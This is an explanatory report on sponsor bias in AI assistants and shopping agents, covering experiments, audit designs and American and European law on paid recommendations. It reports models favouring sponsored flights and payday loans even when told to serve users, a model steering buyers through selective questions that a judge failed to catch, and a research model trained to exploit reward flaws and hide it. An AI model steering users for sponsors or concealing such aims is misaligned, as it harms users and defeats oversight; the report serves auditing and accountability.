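The study is evidence that keeping advertisements out of a model's context matters, because labelling an advertisement there is not enough to stop it from affecting the answer. The results don't show that ChatGPT's advertisements change its medical answers, since OpenAI says it keeps the two apart.

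### Agents that shop

Shopping agents can't easily keep advertisements out of their context, because their work requires reading shop pages and search results. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found that agents were less likely to choose products tagged "sponsored" but more likely to choose ones that the platform endorsed, even though the platform has interests of its own.

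*CAVEAT* (2026), a newer test, is less reassuring about the tag. In its simulated shop, the agent GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low setting, made the best purchase every time when the page had no commercial tricks, but 63.3% of the time when sponsored products appeared near the top of the results. Moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60, even though the slots were labelled and the agent could sort the results differently. The two findings may be compatible, since the sponsored slots were also prominent, and their position could outweigh the label's warning.

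Advertising also reaches agents through the outside tools they call for information. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, surveyed 101,363 openly accessible tool servers in November 2026 and found signs of advertising on only 579. But of the 6,499 advertisements they collected, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% gave no indication that they were commercial. The model reads these labels as text, so the user sees one only if the model repeats it. If agents repeated labels as rarely as the models in the drug study mentioned the advertisement, about 3 in 100 of these advertisements would reach the user labelled as advertising. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard data field that the user's app would display regardless of what the model writes.

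An agent's behaviour may also depend on whom it is told it is working for. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cites an experiment by Wadi and Ma (2026) that varied this. They conclude in their title that role assignment "induces sponsorship bias" in language models that make recommendations. If so, the same model could treat a sponsor differently when it acts as a shop's assistant than when it acts as a buyer's agent, and a test in one role wouldn't show how it behaves in the other.

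*Selective Elicitation* tests whether an assistant can steer buyers through the questions it asks. If the sponsor's headphones are more comfortable and a rival's sound better, an assistant that asks only whether the buyer prefers comfort or battery life won't learn that the buyer cares most about sound. In 40 simulated cases, one model, gpt-6-sol, asked the question, and a separate recommender that didn't know who the sponsor was chose the product. Telling the first model that the platform gained from one product, while instructing it to stay helpful, changed nothing. When it was ordered to ask about the sponsor's strength and avoid the rival's, sponsored choices rose from 40% to 70%, leaving 12 of the 40 buyers worse off and none better off.

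A judge then read 20 of the conversations produced by that order and found every recommendation consistent with what the buyer had said, but five of the recommendations were clearly bad for the buyer. A grader that checks only whether the recommendation fits the conversation can't detect that a relevant question was never asked.

### Is obedience a fault of the model?

View from the Wing argues that Wu and colleagues mostly showed that language models follow instructions, which is what a safe model should do. This is a good argument, because businesses need to be able to tell a model which products they sell, and an airline's own assistant should recommend that airline. A model that ignored such instructions would be of little use to them, and one that decided which instructions were too commercial would be hard to predict. On this view, the operator that writes the instruction is at fault.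 Wu and colleagues partly agree. They found that most of the models could be steered towards the user's interests, so they want websites held accountable for their chatbots, as well as the companies that make the models.

But following instructions doesn't explain several of the results. The prompt about payday loans asked for promotion only where the user would benefit, so a model that recommended one to almost everybody in financial trouble was going beyond its instructions or badly misjudging the user's interest. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often after the researchers told them to act only for the customer, and in many cases they recommended it over 90% of the time. An operator that gave that instruction in good faith would usually have made these models favour the sponsor more.

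Responsibility should therefore follow what each company controls. The operator chooses the instruction and can test its effects before launch, so it should be responsible for steering it asked for or could easily have found. The model's developer, often a different company, should be responsible if the model harms users when given an instruction meant to protect them. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never promoted payday loans, which shows that a developer can build a sponsored model that still refuses to promote a harmful product.

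It is harder to defend a model being swayed by an advertisement than a model obeying its operator, because being swayed doesn't serve the user and may not serve the operator either. An agent's developer may gain nothing when the agent buys from a sponsored slot in someone else's shop. The model's developer can train it to give advertising less weight, and the operator can remove promotional text before the model reads it, if the operator can identify that text.

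### Whether newer models do better

Newer and larger models do better on some of these tests, but not reliably. Wu and colleagues found that larger models treated users much better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. The two models that recommended the sponsored flight most often in the replication, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B, were released in 2026. GPT-4o promoted homework services in 4% of trials, down from 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but both models promoted payday loans every time.

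A model that resists a sponsor in the system prompt may still be swayed by an advertisement. Gemini 3 Pro never recommended the expensive sponsored flight to poor users, but the drug advertisements moved all three Gemini models in the medical study by more than 20 points. OpenAI's models moved by 3 to 18 points. The three most advanced Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, showed no net effect. Opus 4.6 also mentioned the advertisement most often, in 56% of its answers, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1.

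Results for the more recent OpenAI models are also mixed. A mild commercial hint had no effect on gpt-6-sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol often bought from the sponsored slot. The differences between companies are larger and more consistent than any trend over time, which suggests that training matters more than general ability. Users can't predict how a model will treat a sponsor in one of these tests from its intelligence or from its maker's record on another.

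## Auditing a deployed assistant for paid bias

The researchers who tested models for sponsor bias wrote the system prompts and chose which airline was the sponsor. An auditor of a deployed assistant can usually do neither, and may not even know which sellers pay the operator.

To prove steering, an auditor has to show that the assistant favors paying businesses when price, quality and fit with the user's request are the same. If an assistant recommends a commission-paying hotel in 25% of answers and a similar non-paying hotel in 20%, the 5-point gap could be due to steering, but the paying hotel might also be cheaper, better reviewed or better known.

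### Other reasons to recommend a partner

Ordinary differences between sellers can easily produce a gap of 5 percentage points. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), researchers randomly assigned doctors' ratings, fees and other details, then asked seven models, most of them small, to choose a doctor. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 made the models 31.4 points more likely to choose that doctor, compared with an average chance of 20%. Raising the fee from $90 to $190 made them 20 points less likely to do so. If the effect of ratings is proportional, a lead of 0.2 stars would add nearly 8 points.

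An auditor can record ratings and prices and adjust for them. Fame is harder to adjust for, because a model learns which brands are well known from its training text. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand mentions by GPT, Gemini and Perplexity, found that popularity helps to predict which brands they name. Well-known brands can also afford more advertising, so advertisers would probably appear in answers more often than other companies even if payment had no effect.

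A company's name alone can sometimes bias a model's judgement. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) changed only the advertiser in otherwise identical cases and had GPT-4o judge how relevant each advertisement was. Unfavourable judgements were 0.9 points less common on one measure and 4.9 points less common on another when the advertiser was the larger of two job platforms. An auditor who swaps two hotels' names and finds a 5-point gap has therefore found a bias, but payment may not have caused it.

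### What each level of access can prove

An auditor with no special access can only ask the assistant questions, as any user can. The answers are enough to show what the assistant recommends, whether it leaves out cheaper options and whether it labels advertisements. They can also disprove a promise about where advertisements appear. But they can rarely prove that payment caused a recommendation, because the auditor doesn't know who paid or when.

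Payment records make a natural experiment possible. Suppose 40 hotels start paying commission in different months. If each hotel's share of recommendations rises soon after it starts paying, while the shares of hotels not yet paying stay level, quality and fame are unlikely explanations, since neither changes that suddenly at 40 hotels. Researchers use the public records of payments to American doctors in much the same way. A hotel might cut its prices in the month it starts paying, so the auditor needs to track prices too. The auditor also can't tell from the records whether the payment worked through the system prompt, the ranking or something else.

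An auditor with inside access can run a true paired test by giving the assistant the same request twice and changing only the payment data. Any consistent difference in the answers comes from the payment. For example, when ChatGPT ranked merchants partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout, an auditor inside OpenAI could have removed that factor and counted how many paying merchants fell in the ranking. System prompts and internal messages can also show whether anyone intended the result.

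| Access | Best available test | What it can prove | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside queries only | Compare answers across sellers, accounts and dates | What the assistant recommends, labels and leaves out | Whether payment was the cause |
| Queries and payment records | Check whether recommendations change when payments start, stop or rise | That recommendations follow payment, if nothing else changed at the same time | How payment got into the answer |
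| Prompts, rankings, logs and training data | Repeat real requests with the payment data changed | That payment changes the answer, and at which step | Bias learned in training, and anything the operator withholds |

Even an auditor with inside access should send some queries through the public product, because the copy the operator provides may behave differently from the one the public uses.

### TourMart, a paired test for travel assistants

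Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, built a paired test for companies that sell travel through an AI assistant. These companies already test which version of an assistant sells more, but sales can rise either because the assistant finds better trips or because it pushes worse ones harder. TourMart instead works as follows:

1. A simulator creates small markets, each with a few hotels, airlines and travellers. The hotels and flights form packages, and every traveller has a budget.
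2. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, acts as the travel company's assistant. Its instructions are to maximise the company's commission. It recommends a package to a traveller and writes a message about it.
3. The software writes a second, plain message recommending the same package. It gives only the price, the commission rate and any extras.
4. Another language model plays the traveller. It reads each message separately and scores how well the package seems to fit, how far it trusts the message, how risky the purchase seems and how urgent it feels.
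5. A fixed formula turns those scores into a decision to accept or reject the package.

In the formula, u is what the package is worth to the traveller, p is its price, b is the traveller's budget and τ is the smallest gain the traveller will accept, as a share of the budget. The traveller accepts if

(u − p) + m ≥ τb

where m is the effect of the message:

m = b × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

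The formula limits m to 5% of the budget in either direction.

For example, suppose a traveller with a budget of $2,000 wants to gain at least $100 from a package. The package is worth $1,760 to them and costs $1,700, so the gain is only $60. The plain message scores 0.9 for trust and zero for everything else, which adds $27. This brings the total to $87, so the traveller rejects the package. The sales message scores the same for trust but also scores 0.5 for fit, which adds $57 in all. This brings the total to $117, so the traveller accepts the package even though it is no better.

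Liu ran this comparison on 143 pairs of messages, with the model Qwen-14B as the traveller. The traveller accepted 56.64% of packages after the sales message and 48.95% after the plain one, a difference of 7.69 points. In whole numbers, the pairs came out like this:

| | Accepted after plain message | Rejected after plain message |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted after sales message** | 69 | 12 |
| **Rejected after sales message** | 1 | 61 |

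Liu used the exact McNemar test to check whether chance could explain the difference. The test ignores the 130 pairs in which both messages led to the same decision and uses only the 13 in which the decisions differed. If the type of message didn't matter, each of those 13 would be equally likely to go either way. A split of 12 to 1 or more uneven would then happen only about 0.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

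The same test shows how little a small audit can prove. With Llama-3.1-8B as the traveller, only five decisions differed, all in favour of the sales message. If the message had no effect, five differing decisions would still all go the same way 6.25% of the time, so even a unanimous result could not pass the usual 5% threshold. Liu then extended the test to 270 pairs. Eight decisions differed, again all in the same direction, which would happen by chance 0.8% of the time, and the estimated effect was 2.96 percentage points.

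TourMart is a useful design, but the 7.69 points don't measure the effect of commission alone. The plain message is a short template that states the commission rate, while the other message is sales prose. An assistant that earned no commission but wrote enthusiastically might have done just as well against that template. The simulator also included an assistant told to maximise the traveller's welfare, which would have made a fairer comparison, but Liu didn't use it in the paired test.

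Both messages also promote the same package, so the test can't detect an assistant that picks a package because it pays more, which is the kind of steering regulators worry about most. Liu acknowledges this limitation. The sample included only close decisions that a message could plausibly change, so the average effect over all travellers would be smaller. By Liu's own check, 55.9% of the assistant's messages were refusals or hedges, far above the 20% limit Liu had set for a usable assistant.

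A more basic limitation is that the travellers are models and the assistant was never a live product. Liu says the result is not direct evidence about real customers of a site such as Booking.com, but still offers companies this wording for their compliance reports, "7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired traveler sessions". That wording claims too much, because Liu counted purchases by simulated travellers who were already close to buying.

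A travel company could fix most of these problems by replaying real customers' requests through its own assistant, with and without the commission data, and letting the assistant choose the package each time.

### How many queries an audit needs

An outside auditor who can't switch payments on and off needs far more answers. Say a hotel appears in 20% of answers before it becomes a partner, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 25%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (the test's power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of queries needed in each group, before and after, is

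n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the answers vary by chance. The audit therefore needs about 2,180 queries in total. Detecting a smaller effect takes many more queries, about 4,200 per group for a rise from 20% to 22.5%.

This calculation assumes that the queries are independent and that only the payment differs between the groups. Neither assumption is likely to be true for a live assistant.

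| Situation | Assumption | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent queries | Nothing but the payment changes | 1,090 in each of two groups |
| Repeated prompts | Each prompt asked 10 times, with a correlation of 0.5 between its answers | About 6,000 in each of two groups |
| Personalisation | A separate result for each of 14 types of user | About 1,960 in each of two groups, for every type |
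| Model update | Comparison with hotels that don't pay | About 2,100 in each of four groups |
| Paired test with inside access | 6% of answers switch to the partner and 1% switch away | About 220 pairs |

Asking the same question ten times gives less information than asking ten different questions, because the repeated answers tend to agree. If each prompt is asked m times and the correlation between its answers is ρ, the auditor needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many queries as if the answers were independent. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs 5.5 times as many. Asking 109 prompts ten times each would therefore be equivalent to about 200 independent queries, and the auditor could reliably detect a rise only if it reached about 32%.

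Repeated queries can also affect each other. Search Engine Land reported that some ChatGPT advertisements appeared only on the third or fourth repetition of a query. Auditors should therefore start a new conversation for each query and, if possible, use a different account.

Personalisation means that one account's answers may not represent other people's. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, dealt with this by creating two accounts with the same name, age and behaviour. Differences between what such accounts are shown indicate how much the system varies by chance. Testing each type of user separately multiplies the number of queries needed. It also raises the risk of error, because 14 separate tests at the 5% level have about an even chance of producing at least one false alarm. The 1,960 in the table allows for this.

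Large numbers of test accounts are hard to keep running. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a plan for 1,120 accounts, 80 for each of 14 invented users, but only 826 passed verification. An audit with the same loss rate would have to plan for 36% more accounts than it needed.

Model updates are the most serious problem because a larger sample doesn't correct for them. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads* reports that ChatGPT's average number of citations per answer jumped from 5.7 to 10.4 in December 2025. The marketing agency treats this as preparation for advertising, but OpenAI could have had many other reasons for the change, and the timing alone doesn't show which is right. If an update happened to favour large hotels in the month a large hotel became a partner, more queries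 would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion. The remedy is to check whether the partner gained more than similar hotels that paid nothing, which needs two more groups of queries.

A paired test removes most of this chance variation by using the same model, user and request each time, leaving only the variation in how the assistant words and picks its answers. In the table's example, 220 pairs can replace 2,180 separate queries. The saving disappears if the assistant's answers to a repeated request are completely unrelated. With any design, the auditor has to check the grading by hand, because Maier and colleagues found that software errors could move measured rates by far more than 5 points.

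### Testing ChatGPT's answer independence

Outsiders could test part of OpenAI's promise that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. At launch, OpenAI let Free users turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer messages. If that option is still available, an auditor could create identical Free accounts, turn advertisements off in a random half, and ask all of them the same questions on the same day. If current advertisers' names came up more often in the accounts with advertisements on, the promise would be in serious doubt. Comparing Free accounts with Plus and Pro accounts, which have no advertisements, would be a weaker test because the plans may use different models.

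A willing advertiser could help with an even more direct test by tossing a coin each week to decide whether to run or pause its campaign. The auditor would then know that only the coin determined the payment. SE Ranking, which sells search marketing software, has already bought more than 97,000 views of its own ads in ChatGPT, so such a test is affordable. But neither test can detect bias from training, which would affect the answers whether or not a campaign was running that week.

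No published study of ChatGPT's advertising has done either. The most careful one used 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. In it, Emma Lurie and three colleagues found that the advertisements were clearly separate from the text of the answers, and that accounts representing poorer areas saw more of them. Each additional $1,000 of household income in an account's area lowered the odds of seeing an advertisement by 2%, so an area $20,000 richer had odds about a third lower. The first finding supports what OpenAI says about layout, but it can't show whether the answers treat a company more favorably because it pays.

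*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports SE Ranking's analysis of 50,006 shopping and other commercial prompts on 23 July. ChatGPT showed an advertisement with 12,974 of the answers, always below the text. The answer above the ad named the advertiser in only 4.44% of cases and cited the advertiser's website in 3.63%.

ChatGPT clearly doesn't mention every advertiser in its answers, but without a comparison, the 4.44% rate is consistent with either honest or biased answers. Payment would have raised mentions by about a quarter if the same companies would otherwise have appeared in 3.5% of answers, but not at all if they would have appeared in 5%. The average also includes many advertisements unrelated to the question, about one in seven by SE Ranking's measure, where nobody would expect the answer to name the advertiser. Sending the same prompts from accounts without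 advertisements would have supplied the comparison.

SE Ranking's data are more useful for checking where advertisements appear. At launch, OpenAI ruled out advertisements near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, yet Deda found them on 28.69% of healthcare prompts. These advertisements didn't necessarily break the rule, because a question about buying vitamins may not count as sensitive. OpenAI also changed its advertising rules four times between March and August, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), so an auditor has to establish which rule applied on the day of the test.

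AI Beat summarises an analysis of the data that ChatGPT sends to the user's browser. The analysis found that advertisements arrive in the same stream as the words of the reply, but as separate objects, each with four encrypted codes that only OpenAI can read. These data can't show whether the model read the advertisement, because the browser receives only the finished result. The analysis also found that only OpenAI can follow an advertisement from the first view to the final purchase, so an auditor would need OpenAI's cooperation to get complete payment records.

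The system also changes quickly. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026) first appeared on 15 July, with three days of data. Once the agency had about two weeks of data, the share of answers with advertisements had risen considerably. The product could therefore change substantially during a month-long audit.

All of this is consistent with OpenAI's account, as is the public record on other assistants. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no publicly documented live system that auctions places inside the text of an answer. But nobody outside OpenAI has tested whether payment changes what ChatGPT recommends.

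### Tracing advertisements in the tools agents use

Shopping agents call tool servers for information, and payments to those servers sometimes leave traces that anyone can read. The most common is an affiliate identifier, a code in a link that the shop uses to identify who should earn the commission. Pouryousef and colleagues used such traces in their November 2026 survey of open servers.

The researchers first read each server's description of itself. They then used questions written by a language model to call 355,460 tools that only look up information. They did not open any advertising links, so that no advertiser would pay for a false click. They received advertisements from 226 servers.

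The operators of about half of those 226 servers had inserted the advertisements themselves. The researchers found 173 advertising networks that target AI agents and assistants, but only ten servers' descriptions mentioned one of them. An auditor who wants payment records would therefore have to ask hundreds of small operators rather than a few large networks.

The advertisements in the survey also depended on the question. Pouryousef and colleagues got almost the same advertisements when they repeated a query. When they kept the subject but added an intention to buy, the overlap with the original advertisements fell by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly as much as when they changed the subject. Auditors who ask only neutral questions may therefore miss the advertisements that real shoppers' agents receive. The labelling of each tool's advertisements stayed the same whatever the question.

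Nearly two-thirds of the advertising links hid their destinations, most often behind a redirect on the operator's own website. Ordinary ad-blocking lists don't help much. EasyList, a widely used one, recognised only 4.5% of the links.

The traces are evidence of a conflict of interest, but they don't establish steering. Most of the advertisements whose type the researchers could identify were affiliate links, which an operator can attach to results it would have returned anyway. The researchers couldn't confirm that anyone was paid, and they didn't test whether the advertisements changed what an agent told its user. They also couldn't inspect the 159,724 servers that require a login, so the survey probably missed some that carry advertising.

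### Why bias from training is harder to trace

An auditor with inside access can test the effect of an instruction in the system prompt by deleting it and running the same requests again. But a preference learned in training is spread across the model's billions of parameters, and none of them can be read as an instruction to favour a hotel chain. Switching the payment data on and off may not reveal this preference, because the model can favour the chain either way.

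Selecting models by revenue can build up a preference for sponsored products within a few releases. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of its model before each release and keeps the one that earns the most. The share of sponsored recommendations varies between versions by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. If revenue depends only on that share, the winner will on average be 1.9 points above the typical version. If each new release starts from the last winner, five releases will add more than 9 points. An auditor who searched the company's prompts and emails for an order to favour sponsors would find nothing. The auditor needs records showing how the company chose between versions and whether revenue was one of the measures.

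Payment dates can also help auditors find this kind of bias. Payments that began after the company had finished training and selecting its model can't have influenced either step. The auditor could compare sellers who started paying after that point with similar ones who started shortly before it. If the model recommends the earlier group more often, fame and quality are less likely to be the reason. The comparison needs many sellers, and it fails if the operator signed up the most popular ones first.

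Safety researchers have studied the related problem of finding an objective that a model has learned but doesn't reveal. In an exercise that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its internal numbers and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, prompted the model in unusual ways and used tools that identify concepts inside it.

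Four teams are too few to establish much, but the result supports giving auditors inside access. A paid bias could be much harder to find. Anthropic's researchers planted the objective partly through documents that described the flaws, so the teams had something to search for. An operator that selected a model for revenue would leave no such documents, and a slight preference for one hotel chain is much less noticeable than an objective that affects many kinds of answer.

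Preventing this bias may be easier than detecting it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recommends regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimise advertising and those that align the model with users' interests. Separating them would make a company less likely to select a biased model by accident. An auditor could check the separation without understanding the model, by finding out whether advertising revenue figures ever reached the people who decide which version to release.

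## How existing law and current proposals would treat an assistant that earns referral fees

In the United States, whether an operator breaks the law by favouring sellers who pay depends mostly on what its assistant recommends. An auditor who proves the favouritism has therefore not yet proved a violation. The table compares a flat advertising fee, which the seller owes whatever users do, with a fee that the operator earns only by delivering a customer.

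| The assistant recommends | Main American law | Flat advertising fee | Fee for each customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mortgage lender | Section 8 of RESPA | Legal if the advertisement reaches a wide audience at a reasonable price | Probably illegal if the assistant names only the lender that pays |
| A clinic, to a Medicare patient | Anti-Kickback Statute | Low risk if set in advance at market value | Depends on the purpose of the payment |
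| A brokerage account | Securities Exchange Act | Legal | Usually legal per account opened, but a share of trading commissions requires registration |
| Headphones | Federal Trade Commission Act | Legal if labelled | Legal if disclosed |

### A fee for naming a mortgage lender

Suppose a borrower asks an assistant where to get a $400,000 mortgage. The assistant names one lender, and its operator earns $60 for passing on the borrower's details. Under the 2023 test for comparison sites, the result depends on whether the assistant chose that lender neutrally.

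An operator that names a single lender has a weak defence. HUD's 1996 statement, which the CFPB still applied in 2023, warned that a system listing one provider with basic information offers hardly any service worth paying for, "only a referral". The operator would be much safer if it ranked ten lenders neutrally and charged each the same listing fee.

The opinion also helps settle whether an automated answer is an "action directed to a person", a question a chatbot operator would be sure to raise. The Bureau reasoned that a site responding to a consumer's request directs its action at that consumer, and this reasoning fits an assistant's reply even better than a page of rankings. A lender wouldn't avoid the rule by paying through an advertising network, because the Bureau treats money that someone else pays on the lender's behalf as the lender's payment.

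Suppose the lender pays $10,000 a month for a labelled card below the answer. If every user in Ohio sees the card, it is ordinary advertising. If the advertising system picks the card because this borrower has just asked about mortgages, it is harder to classify, although the label and separate position make it look less like an endorsement. A fee for each completed loan is riskier than either version because the lender pays only for business it receives. Such a fee could also trigger the licensing rules for mortgage originators.

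It's uncertain how much weight a court would give the opinion. The law firm Goodwin noted in *CFPB Advisory Opinion Details RESPA Implications* (2023) that the Bureau can't create new law this way. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But RESPA protects a company that follows such an opinion in good faith, even if the Bureau later rescinds it, so neutral ranking remains the safe choice.

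The Bureau's power over advertising systems has become less clear. Federal law exempts companies that only sell advertising time or space from some consumer protection rules. In 2022 the Bureau said that digital marketers who help choose which customers see an advertisement don't qualify for this exemption. That interpretation would have covered an operator that matches lenders to conversations, but the Bureau withdrew it in a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

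A state is a more likely plaintiff than the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, although a Bureau adviser called the agency's enforcement agenda "robust" in June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Policy Update* (2026). Pennsylvania's case against mortgage brokerages that sold shares to estate agents, described by Orrick, uses a federal consumer finance law that state attorneys general can enforce. One federal appeals court has held that borrowers who sue must show that the referral raised their costs, a requirement that doesn't apply to governments.

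### A fee when a Medicare patient books a clinic

A Medicare patient tells an assistant about a painful knee. The assistant suggests a clinic and books an appointment, and the clinic pays the assistant's operator $50 for the booking. The Anti-Kickback Statute applies because a federal programme may pay for the visit, and whether the fee violates the statute depends on why the clinic pays it.

The closest precedent is Zocdoc, a doctor directory that charges booking fees. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) agreed to tolerate those fees in 2019 and again in 2023. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims explains in *OIG Approves Online Platform's Per-Booking Fees* that the anti-kickback statute covered the fees partly because clinics were paying the site to arrange and recommend care.

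An assistant's operator can't rely on those opinions, and the assistant's recommendation is closer to a doctor's referral than to a directory listing. *OIG Advisory Opinion No. 23-04* describes a service in which Zocdoc's users choose the type of care, the area and the time, and an algorithm lists matching providers. When the patient describes the knee problem to an assistant, the assistant decides what kind of clinic the patient needs and might name only one.

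Two appeals courts have since made such fees easier to defend. On 14 April 2025, one ruled in favour of Zocdoc and another in favour of Mark Sorenson, a distributor of orthopaedic braces, according to Venable's *Defense-Friendly Anti-Kickback Statute and False Claims Act Marketing and Advertising Decisions* (2025). Sorenson had paid marketing companies to find patients. The court overturned his conviction because those companies advertised the braces, while doctors he didn't pay decided whether to prescribe them. The law firm Foley, in *Health Care Marketing*, considers the ruling a crucial interpretation of what counts as a referral. An assistant's operator would argue that it only advertises and the patient decides. Prosecutors would answer that the assistant influences patients in a way that a brace advertisement doesn't. No court has settled which side is right.

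A flat monthly fee is safer because, unlike a fee per booking, it can meet the safe harbour for service contracts. Zocdoc began with a flat subscription but switched to booking fees because the subscription kept many providers off the site, according to JD Supra's *OIG Again Concludes That Online Health Care Provider Marketplace Does Not Violate*. A percentage of the patient's bill would be riskier than $50 a booking, since the operator would earn more when the clinic provided more services. In a warning about another referral platform, the inspector general said such incentives can contribute to unnecessary services, according to the law firm Clark Hill.

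Anti-kickback law may still apply to an operator whose patients pay cash. Some states ban kickbacks regardless of who pays the bill, and Wilson Sonsini's *But "We Don't Take Insurance"* (2026) lists percentage-based pay among the arrangements that attract the most scrutiny.

### A fee for opening a brokerage account

Suppose a broker pays an assistant's operator $100 for each user who opens an account and puts money in it. American securities law has no general ban on this. The main question is whether the operator has itself become a broker, which would require it to register.

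Whether the operator is treated as a broker depends on whether its pay is tied to trades. The SEC treats a share of trading commissions as strong evidence that someone is acting as a broker. A flat advertising fee poses little risk, as does a fixed $100 per account if the operator takes no part in the trading. The $100 still gives the operator a reason to recommend one broker over another, but the law mainly requires the broker to control how its promoters describe it.

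M1 Finance, a broker, paid about 1,700 social media influencers a flat fee for each new customer who opened and funded an account. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, fined the company $850,000 in 2024 because the influencers made misleading or unbalanced claims and the company hadn't reviewed their posts. FINRA did not object to the fee itself. A broker that paid for an assistant's recommendations would have to supervise text that changes with every conversation, which may be hard without help from the assistant's operator.

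If the account is with an investment adviser, such as a service that manages portfolios automatically, the SEC's marketing rule also applies. The adviser must make sure that anyone it pays for an endorsement clearly discloses the payment and the conflict of interest. The rule covers statements by a "person". That probably includes a model's text, because the operator publishes the text and is legally a person, though a company might argue otherwise.

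The operator takes a greater risk if the assistant also says what to buy. A company that is paid to give advice about securities may be an investment adviser, which owes the user a fiduciary duty. In 1985 the Supreme Court exempted newsletters that give disinterested, impersonal advice to the general public. An assistant that knows the user's age and savings, and earns $100 if they act on its answer, would have trouble showing that its advice is either disinterested or impersonal.

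### A commission on headphones

No special law governs recommendations of headphones, so an operator may take a 4% commission, but it may not deceive the user about the commission. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the decision, and leaving information out can count as deception.

The FTC's endorsement guides apply this rule to paid praise. Endorsers must clearly disclose any connection with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much the audience trusts the endorsement. Since 2023 the guides' definition of an endorser has included something that only appears to be an individual, which makes it harder for an operator to argue that a chatbot can't endorse anything. Online disclosures should be "unavoidable", so a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

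Guidance on search engines fits assistants more closely. FTC staff wrote to search companies in 2002 and 2013, telling them to separate paid results clearly from unpaid ones. The 2013 letter said that a user who asks a voice service for an Italian restaurant must be able to hear and understand the disclosure. A staff article in 2023 extended this guidance to chatbots, adding that people should know when a commercial relationship leads an AI product to steer them. None of these documents binds a court. In September 2025, as part of an inquiry focused on children, the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from users' engagement.

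The most useful precedent is the FTC's case against LendEDU, a loan comparison site that claimed its rankings were objective while selling higher positions and ratings. The FTC settled the case in 2020. An assistant that calls a pair of headphones "the best for you" because it earns a commission on them would be doing much the same.

A flat fee for a labelled card below the answer already fits the search guidance. A commission is harder to judge, mainly because it is unclear whether a "Sponsored" tag is enough when the model has also played down the rival headphones. The tag is accurate, but a reasonable user might still take the comparison for honest advice.

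OpenAI has promised that payments do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If they did, the FTC could take action against the false statement without deciding whether an answer is an endorsement. An operator that made no such promise would be harder to pursue.

### European rules on paid ranking

The European Union regulates paid ranking more directly. Since May 2022, its list of practices that are always unfair has included showing search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments made "specifically for achieving higher ranking". Because the practice is on the list, a regulator doesn't have to prove that it misled anyone.

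The law's wording fits assistants well because it defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them, and a search can start from a keyword, a phrase "or other input". The law's preamble counts an increased commission as payment if it leads to a higher position. A European developer that ranked shoes by the extra commission Shopify's merchants offer would therefore have to disclose that beside the results. A flat membership fee that every seller pays doesn't count as payment for ranking unless it buys a better position.

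OpenAI's former ranking rule favoured merchants with Instant Checkout. Had the rule applied in Europe, it would have been hard to say whether this counted as paid ranking. The preamble also treats a seller's acceptance of additional obligations as indirect payment if it specifically leads to a higher ranking, but OpenAI could have argued that the rule rewarded the convenience of Instant Checkout rather than the fee.

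The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each advertisement as such in real time, say on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it, and give the main reasons why the user is seeing it. It is unclear how far these rules cover chatbots, because the Act defines a platform as a service that spreads information from its users to the public, while an assistant mostly writes to one person.

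ChatGPT's search feature might count as a search engine instead. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users for it in the European Union in 2025, well above the 45 million at which the Commission can impose the strictest duties. One of these duties is to keep a public archive of advertisements that names the advertisers and whoever paid for the ads. The archive would give auditors some of the payment records they need, but it doesn't have to include the amounts paid.

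### Bills that restrict advertising in chatbots

American reformers have mostly treated advertising in chatbots as a matter of privacy. The main model is Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, which three consumer and privacy groups published in January for legislators to copy. It would forbid a provider to process a user's chat log in order to:

1. decide whether to show the user an advertisement;
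2. decide which product to advertise; or
3. customise the advertisement or how it appears.

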